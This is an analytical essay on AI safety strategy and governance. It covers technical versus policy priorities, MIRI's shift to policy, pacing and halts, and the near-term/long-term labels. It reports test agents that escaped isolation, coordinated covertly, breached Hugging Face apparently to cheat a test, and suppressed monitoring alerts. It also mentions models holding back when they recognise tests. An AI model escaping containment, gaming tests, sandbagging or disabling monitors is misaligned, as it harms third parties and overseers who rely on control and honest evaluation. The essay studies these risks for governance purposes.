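A careful AI company may be able to get its competitors to adopt safer practices. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now runs Anthropic, calls this a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that competitors can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Amodei also asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the policy. He gives no figures, and he admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence. He doesn't think the safety gains justify this, because he considers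 even the best current safety practice badly inadequate.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, object to dividing AI safety into technical methods and governance. They think safety is a property of an AI system in its social setting.

### A model with two factors

Let *p* be the chance that researchers find an adequate safety method in time. Let *q* be the chance that, if they do, developers adopt it wherever it is needed. Then

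P(success) = *p* × *q*.

If *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Technical work that adds 0.1 to *p* raises that chance to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while policy work that adds 0.1 to *q* raises it only to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If instead *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, the same additions give 0.14 for technical work and 0.18 for policy work. Adding to one factor raises the chance of success by the amount added times the other factor, so the same addition helps more when made to the smaller factor.

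This assumes that both additions cost the same. Suppose a year's budget could add either *a* to *p* or *b* to *q*. Technical work is the better buy only if *qa* is greater than *pb*. With the original numbers, policy work is the better buy if *b* is more than two and a half times *a*. Two people can therefore agree on both starting chances and still disagree about where to spend the money. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and we can't work them out from the number of people on each side, which a later section gives.

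The factors also affect each other. Regulation can buy research time, which is the argument of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Suppose researchers have a constant chance *h* of finding an adequate method in any year, and *T* years before they need it. Then

*p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

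If researchers have a 5% chance of success each year (*h*), their total chance of success (*p*) is 23% after five years and 40% after ten. A rule that delayed dangerous systems from year five to year ten would therefore nearly double the chance of success, even if it had no effect on adoption. If *h* is only 0.2%, the same delay raises *p* from 1% to 2%, and researchers would need about 110 years to reach 20%. Someone who believes *h* is 5% therefore has reason to ask for a slowdown, while someone who believes it is 0.2% has reason to ask for a very long halt.

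Technical work can likewise substitute for policy, because safety methods that slow a system less are easier to adopt. If engineers cut the loan agent's loss of speed from a third to a fiftieth, most banks might use the new version without a law requiring it. If that raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, success would rise from 0.10 to 0.16 with *p* unchanged.

Work on one factor can also damage the other. A law might commit every developer to a method that later proves useless and discourage the search for a better one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

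### Safety in a social setting

Lazar and Nelson wrote *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) for *Science* as Britain was putting £100 million into a taskforce on AI models and preparing its first safety summit. They argued that the technical agenda then setting research priorities could not answer critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit AI's current and potential dangers. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes this approach as placing a technical system's risks within the larger systems of people and technology it belongs to.

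For the model, their objection means that nobody can judge whether a method is "adequate", and so estimate *p*, without knowing who will use it and how. Suppose the loan agent passes 200 doubtful applications a day to human reviewers. One bank employs ten reviewers, who can spend about twenty minutes on each file. Another employs one, who has less than two and a half minutes per file. Her manager rewards her for the number of files she closes, the same bad incentive that led the agent to close files unread. She will probably approve most of what the agent recommends. Both banks use the same agent and safeguard, so testing the agent alone could not show which arrangement is safe.

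This example shows that technical work isn't enough, which is a weaker claim than Lazar and Nelson's. Researchers can still improve the agent separately from its setting, and some failures depend little on that setting. For example, adding reviewers would not stop an agent that could deceive any reviewer. The two-factor model also remains usable if *p* refers to a method that is adequate for a stated kind of institution, though estimating *p* then requires studying institutions such as banks as well as models.

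The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* is more moderate. It proposes extending existing safety work by treating AI systems as parts of larger social systems, and it finds considerable overlap between groups that have often quarrelled. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting of such groups at Stanford, which brought together researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The two groups also disagree about whose harms should come first, but someone on either side of that question could still accept the example of the two banks.

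### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has moved from technical research to policy and public argument, after several earlier changes of direction. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what people now call alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

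In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. Recent language models had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. In autumn 2023, its researchers' median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

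MIRI's other, more hopeful reason was that politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum in the US Senate by asking those present for their probability of doom. Bourgon conceded that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to succeed.

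This decision is compatible with the two-factor model because MIRI was trying to increase *T*, the time available, rather than *q*. If *p* is close to zero, raising *q* achieves almost nothing, because there will be no method to adopt. MIRI wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the problem far better. It also wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project, in case they weren't yet ready to stop development. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to raise *h* as well as *T*, because they thought that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to enhance the human mind.

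Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in the same announcement. She thought MIRI was best at research and should do more technical work to support regulation, such as working out how to write safety standards that use sound measurements. She expected that strong evidence would persuade regulators and company leaders more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public would.

Outside critics disputed the premise that technical research had run out of time. One commenter thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, many of them with the same background assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists, for example, held on to the ether because they shared a mistaken belief in absolute rest, and then Einstein changed the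 field in a few years. This example shows that ideas can change quickly, but it isn't evidence of how often they do.

Another commenter feared that if MIRI kept saying alignment was very hard and some apparent progress followed, nobody would listen to its other warnings. The reply was that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. Someone answering on MIRI's behalf added that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI also posted the announcement, predicted that it would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

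Events since then give only a partial test of these predictions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on the subject was an instant bestseller and that a congressman held it up in Congress. This is evidence of public attention, but governments have not agreed to a halt. There is also little sign that technical recruits disappeared. AISI's Alignment Project alone drew more than 800 applications, though nobody knows how many there would have been if MIRI had kept quiet.

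By November 2026, some people in AI safety had given up on policy for much the same reason that MIRI had lost hope in research. They feared that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more capable successors on their own, would become possible before any law could take effect. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, consider it premature to give up. In the same week, California proposed emergency shutdowns, which resemble part of MIRI's off switch, and independent monitors inside AI companies.

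### Halting development and managing it

"Governance" covers two aims. Some people want governments to halt or slow the development of more capable AI. Others want development to continue under rules about how companies test, release and report on their models. Someone can think governance matters more than technical work and still oppose one of these aims.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates AI development. Singer and colleagues describe it as a law under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain powers to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic's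 *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further by requiring companies to report regularly on their overall risks and to use at least one qualified independent evaluator.

At the other extreme, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that MIRI's objective is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI (2025) has since described planning how to do this, from the general approach to small details, as a main part of its governance work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out another version, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Letting so many catch up would, on its own, make voluntary adoption by every company less likely, so the plan depends on governments being able to verify what all of them are doing.

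"Pacing" lies between a halt and ordinary regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing. Amodei's proposals for legislation would manage development through risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies. He also wants a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

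Amodei still rejects a pause. He thinks it is infeasible, that AI will bring great benefits, that careful companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. MIRI denies that companies can build it safely with present knowledge, which is the same disagreement about *h*. Whether a pause would let authoritarian states get ahead is a separate dispute. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and less valuable secrets to steal. MIRI has collected statements by Chinese officials expressing willingness to cooperate on AI. Officials can say this without meaning it, so the case for an agreement depends mostly on whether each side could check what the other was doing.

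Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, proposes that if no global agreement arrives, the most careful companies should stop together near the threshold of superintelligence, for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows, and spend those months on alignment research. They would have very advanced AI systems to help them, so in the model's terms they would be using a short *T* when *h* was highest. He calls this plan dangerous but can't find a much better one without a treaty. He supports work towards a global pause, but objects to telling careful companies to stop alone, because they would lose the lead that this backup plan requires. The plan needs both good alignment methods and managers who will actually stop.

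### What one rule needs

Halting AI development and managing it both require ways to measure AI systems and check on their developers. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, named this work technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that support effective governance. It includes much of what Thiergart wanted MIRI to do.

A rule might require a developer to keep any AI agent that can break into well-defended computers isolated from the internet until the developer has shown that it can control the agent. To enforce this rule, a regulator would need a capability threshold, a test, access for the testers and a way to verify compliance.

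The threshold determines which agents are covered. Training computation is the easiest quantity to use, because developers know it without testing anything. SB 53, for instance, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But computation is an increasingly poor guide to ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

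backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took this as bad news for any treaty that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, since people could build dangerous systems on smaller ones. One reply was that it depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, a fixed threshold becomes weaker as training methods improve. If developers need a third as much computation each year to reach the same ability, then after three years they need only 1/27 of the original amount. A threshold that began at 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ to cover the same systems.

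OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into computers.

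A direct test would have the agent attack copies of protected networks and count how often it succeeds. A low success rate may understate the agent's ability, because the testers may not have prompted or equipped it well, or because it may have recognised the test and held back. The regulator also has to decide what success rate makes an agent "able", and whether one network in fifty is enough. A company that runs a thousand copies at once would have an incentive to say it isn't, even though some of those copies would probably succeed.

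Testers also need access to models that the company uses internally and hasn't released, and to versions without safeguards, because the public version of a model may refuse to attack anything. Amodei recommends using evaluators who have much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some.

Finally, someone has to verify that the company is obeying the rule. An inspector must be able to confirm that the company is running the agent the testers examined, and that the agent is still isolated weeks later. A halt is harder to verify, because inspectors must show that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model anywhere. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, an American research organisation, wants the United States to build verification technology now, before anyone knows which agreements the country will want.

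### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

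The imaginary rule would have covered these agents. OpenAI knew that its models had advanced hacking abilities and was running a test to measure them, so the threshold and the test would have identified the agents as dangerous. But the agents bypassed the controls that should have kept them off the internet, and the test itself caused the harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models while it trains and experiments with them. Testers often have good reason to do this, but it makes any escape from the test more dangerous.

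Verification failed too. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. An inspector who relied on OpenAI's own reports would have concluded that the agents were still isolated. Better access might not have been enough either, because OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

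California's SB 53 didn't help because its disclosure and enforcement rules didn't cover the attack. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. The company had opposed the law, but it then asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal defines an incident fairly precisely, but it would require the kind of monitoring that had just failed.

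In November, Bonta sued OpenAI under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws apply without a capability threshold or a test of the model, and they also let the state investigate. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also said that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

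The older laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and their fines are small for a company of this size. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, though it could count them very differently. Bonta's stronger demands are for the surrender of profits and orders that would change how OpenAI works.

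Bonta blames the attack on a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. This is close to how Lazar and Nelson explain accidents, since he looks beyond the model to the people who decided how to test it. But the agents also cheated on their test and got out of their enclosure, and a more cautious company would still need to know how to prevent both. The independent monitors that California proposed in November could insist on slower testing and report what they saw. They would also need records that the agents can't alter, and engineers still have to build the systems to keep them.

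## What do "near-term" and "long-term" mean?

The attack on Hugging Face did its damage in July 2026, so judged by its date it was a near-term harm. But AI systems that escape containment and pursue something their makers didn't want are a standard example of long-term risk. The labels conflict here because people use them to answer several different questions.

### Four questions and two labels

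*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared earlier definitions and found that even a single author could define the two terms by different criteria. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that appear or become much more serious once AI is far more advanced. Under these definitions, an issue that society faces today and that far more advanced AI will make much worse is both near-term and long-term, while an issue that today's AI will cause in twenty years is neither.

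Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions that the labels run together.

- **Capabilities.** Does the issue concern existing AI or much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts.** Will people feel the effects immediately or far in the future?
- **Certainty.** Do researchers understand the issue well, or is it still speculative?
- **Extremity.** Does the researcher care about harms of every size, or mainly about very large ones?

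Only capabilities and impacts have to do with time, and both are spectrums. Certainty and extremity are more like reasons for choosing a subject. These two tend to conflict, because the most extreme harms are usually speculative. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict is a major cause of the divide between the two communities.

People who confuse the dimensions can end up arguing about different questions. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts didn't expect it any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superintelligence was coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

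Four cases show what happens when capabilities and impacts are kept apart.

| Case | AI required | When people feel the effects |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring program marks down women's applications | Already in use | Now |
| Surveillance tools weaken political opposition | Already in use | Over decades |
| AI agents replace office workers | A few years more advanced | Within a few years of their arrival |
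| People lose control of AI | Far more advanced | From its arrival, perhaps permanently |

Nearly everyone would call the hiring program near-term and the loss of control long-term. The surveillance case fits neither label well. A government can already use face recognition to identify people at a protest. If those people stop protesting and the opposition never recovers, the political effects could last generations longer than the software. Someone who studies existing systems might measure how often the software misidentifies people, and someone who studies the distant future might work on superintelligence, so neither would study these political effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their research in this part of the grid because few others worked there.

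The job losses are in the middle on both dimensions. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an undated article from the University of Cambridge, recommends more work on effects 5 to 15 years away. It appeals to the Collingridge dilemma: people can't predict a technology's effects while it is new and often can't change them once they are obvious. Effects 5 to 15 years away might be close enough to predict while there is still time to change them.

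Even the grid leaves out how long an effect lasts. A woman whom the hiring program rejects today may earn less for the rest of her career, so a harm that starts now can still affect people many years later. Loss of control might start within a few years and be permanent.

### Baum's realignment

The two communities also differ in what first drew them to AI. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) calls them presentists and futurists. Some futurists want to build human-level AI because it is the field's oldest ambition. Others have an ethical motive. They reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and since there may be vastly more of them, anything that could change humanity's whole future matters more than anything that couldn't. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality can lead one person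 to oppose racial bias in sentencing and another to neglect it because its effects on the distant future may be small. Presentists mostly prefer to work on systems that exist, and many researchers fear that speculation will damage their reputations.

Baum would replace this division with one between "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who think they should develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who care about society would then be on the same side. They could encourage other researchers to do the same, work on technical problems that affect both current and future AI, and help governments build expertise. Baum's example of such technical work is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which both presentists and futurists had praised.

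He also discusses a proposal to write laws in general terms so that they still apply when technology changes. California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports this idea because it relies on older laws that don't mention AI agents.

The new division is less useful now than it was in 2018. The companies building the most advanced AI say they are doing it for humanity's benefit, which would make them societalists, but many of their decisions have commercial motives that fit neither group. Baum also expects societalists to keep disagreeing about which effects matter most. His proposal gives them reasons to cooperate where one project serves both sides, but it doesn't settle whether a funder with a single grant should pay for an audit of hiring software or research on loss of control.

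*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) keeps the distinction but argues that each side has its own reasons to pay attention to the other. Today's policies, research directions and collaborations could greatly affect the distant future, so people who care about that future should care about them. If a regulator gains the power to inspect the bank's loan agent for bias, for instance, its inspectors will learn how to get access to a company's models, a skill they would also need for testing an agent that might escape. People who work on immediate problems can use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

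*Bridging the gap* proposes that the two sides make an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, a legal term for agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. Both sides could support the inspections, one to protect applicants and the other to prepare for more dangerous systems. The agreement would last only as long as both sides had reason to support the same policy.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

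Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh connect work on present and future problems, while the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) connects the harms themselves. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that it happens abruptly, usually because a superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative hypothesis belongs with the surveillance case in the grid, because AI that already exists could contribute to a catastrophe decades away.

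Her main example is set in 2040. Fabricated video has made it hard for people to agree on basic facts, governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices give criminals millions of ways into the network. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash. People don't trust official announcements, so governments struggle to restore order or coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the AI systems involved is superintelligent, and society might have survived any one of these problems alone.

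A small calculation shows why gradual damage could matter so much. Suppose society collapses if a shock is larger than its resilience, *R*, and large shocks are rarer than small ones, so that

P(collapse in one shock) = e^(−*R*).

If *R* is 10, about one shock in 22,000 causes collapse. If accumulated damage reduces *R* to 5, about one in 150 does. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a long series of disruptions could make a catastrophe far more likely without causing one directly. The hypothesis depends on *R* continuing to fall. If people repair the damage between disruptions, the risk doesn't accumulate.

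One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but weaker evidence that its effects would be permanent, because most economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring, and she wants researchers to test the hypothesis with simulations. Until they do, its probability is very uncertain, but the probability of the decisive hypothesis is very uncertain too.

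For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do. She doesn't claim that every social harm could contribute to extinction. A biased hiring program may contribute if it helps destroy trust in institutions, but it is unfair to the applicants either way. An auditor can justify fixing it without showing any connection to extinction.

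### What short timelines do to the labels

In AI safety, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. The shorter the timeline, the less sense it makes to call the most advanced AI "long-term".

Much of the debate relies on tests by METR, an American nonprofit. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for one model in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026). On METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons doubled every four months. If that rate continued, the horizon *t* months after March 2026 would be

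*H*(*t*) = 12 × 2^(*t*/4) hours.

It would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, when *t* = 4 × log₂(2000/12), which is about 30 months, or late summer 2028.

This date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. At two doublings a year, slightly faster than the average Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, AI would not get there until late 2029. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would move the date by about five months (4 × log₂ 2.3).

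A bigger doubt is whether the tasks represent ordinary work, since most are software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

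Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies. At a stricter standard of 80% success, an extrapolation for September 2026 gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, so the estimate was about 12 minutes. If both horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag about 28 months behind the extrapolation. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than that, which would make the lag longer. However, the 26.7 hours was converted from a general index of AI ability rather than measured by METR, and Naam acknowledges objections that the index may be a poor choice and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

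Forecasts for a broader milestone are much more distant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about affordable commercial AI that could outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Someone who gave both of the median expert's answers would put the chance by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

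The survey's short-range forecasts soon looked too cautious. The median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Cotra's forecast soon looked too cautious as well. In January she guessed that the horizon at 50% success, then about five hours, would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, the estimate was already 12 hours, though its uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

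These mistakes are a reason to take earlier dates seriously, but METR's trend and the 2050 median don't contradict each other. AI could complete a year's programming in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or manager at much of their work. Its effects could also arrive before it had mastered every occupation, especially if it speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

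In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes two conclusions people might draw from that assessment. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than they thought, and he considers the evidence for this strong. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He changed his view on this only moderately, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. A short timeline to automated AI research therefore doesn't imply a short timeline to superintelligence.

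Suppose one researcher expects AI that could escape human control in 2028 and another expects it in 2050. If "long-term" refers to a date, their work on the same problem gets different labels, and those labels have to change whenever the forecasts do. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known forecasters, moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The effects of present-day AI can also last beyond both researchers' dates. If a bank's AI loan agent unfairly refuses someone a thirty-year mortgage in 2026, the family may still be poorer in 2056.

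Short timelines also give people who care only about those alive today a reason to work on AI safety. Baum's futurists needed an argument about future generations because they thought the dangerous technology might be decades or centuries away. If it could arrive in a few years, most of the people it endangers are already alive.

### AI as a normal technology

Very capable AI may take a long time to change society, even if it arrives soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades, because companies have to reorganise their work, people have to learn new skills, and regulators and customers demand caution where mistakes are dangerous. Factories similarly gained little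 from replacing steam engines with electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity, which took about forty years.

In the grid, this view places impacts much later than capabilities. In 2028 an AI agent might be able to handle every loan application, but banks might need until the 2040s to trust it, change their procedures and settle who is liable for its mistakes. The delay would give societies time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make societies more resilient, rather than policies aimed at preventing one particular catastrophe. They expect people to keep control of AI largely through familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system can access.

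The weak results on judgment fit this account, and Newsroom America reports that they didn't surprise Kapoor. But slow adoption offers less protection against harm that starts inside an AI company. Developers use their own models long before most businesses do, and an agent can attack an organisation that has never adopted it.

### One incident under both labels

The July attack was a harm of this kind. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that by 21 July OpenAI had said its own models were responsible. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's AI Agents Went Rogue and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) summarises the company's longer report of 26 August. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards for a test and meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but the agents improvised a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Those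 that attacked Hugging Face combined several previously unknown security flaws, and they also breached another organisation, which the report doesn't name. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

Many commentators treated it as an ordinary security failure. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that researchers found the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. This is compatible with the later report, since an attacker can use new flaws and still make enough noise for a good defender to notice. *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (Gebru and Bender, 2026), an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argues that the real problem was poor security and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

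Others saw a prediction come true. One headline in TechRadar's *'An agent could be instructed to dox a former romantic partner'* calls the attack "science fiction that happened". The attack resembles what theorists had described, because access to other computers is useful for many goals, including a high score on a test. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects to the panic and writes that the agents weren't properly restricted and were following a logical path to an outside server. That explanation fits the theorists' warning that, even without malice or a wish to escape, an agent could take a logical path to its goal through something its makers wanted it to leave alone.

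Both descriptions can therefore be true. The attack was near-term on all of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions because it involved existing AI, had immediate effects, certainly happened and did limited damage. It resembles the long-term case only in how the agents behaved, and concluding that far more capable agents would behave the same way requires extrapolation. The two descriptions suggest different fixes. Better isolation of OpenAI's test computers might have prevented this attack, whatever the agents were trying to do. If later agents become better at finding flaws than engineers are at closing them, isolation will be less reliable, and developers will need agents that don't look for a way out.

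## Does concern about catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Many researchers in AI ethics argue that warnings about extinction take attention, money and political effort away from people whom AI systems are already harming.

### The distraction argument

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers at Google and Canadian universities, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument that concern about catastrophe draws attention from present harms. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around a few subjects. The essay argues that a subject as dramatic as extinction can then crowd out surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and lost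 jobs.

Richards and colleagues also think that misplaced priorities can lead to the wrong rules. For example, a legislature might restrict the release of models and training data to stop a dangerous AI from spreading. That could make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI systems and for regulators to prevent monopolies.

They accept that most people who warn of extinction are sincere, and they want some research on it to continue. They object to making the risk of extinction a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the heads of several AI companies proposed in 2023. They point out that an asteroid could also destroy humanity, but societies spend little on preventing a strike because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

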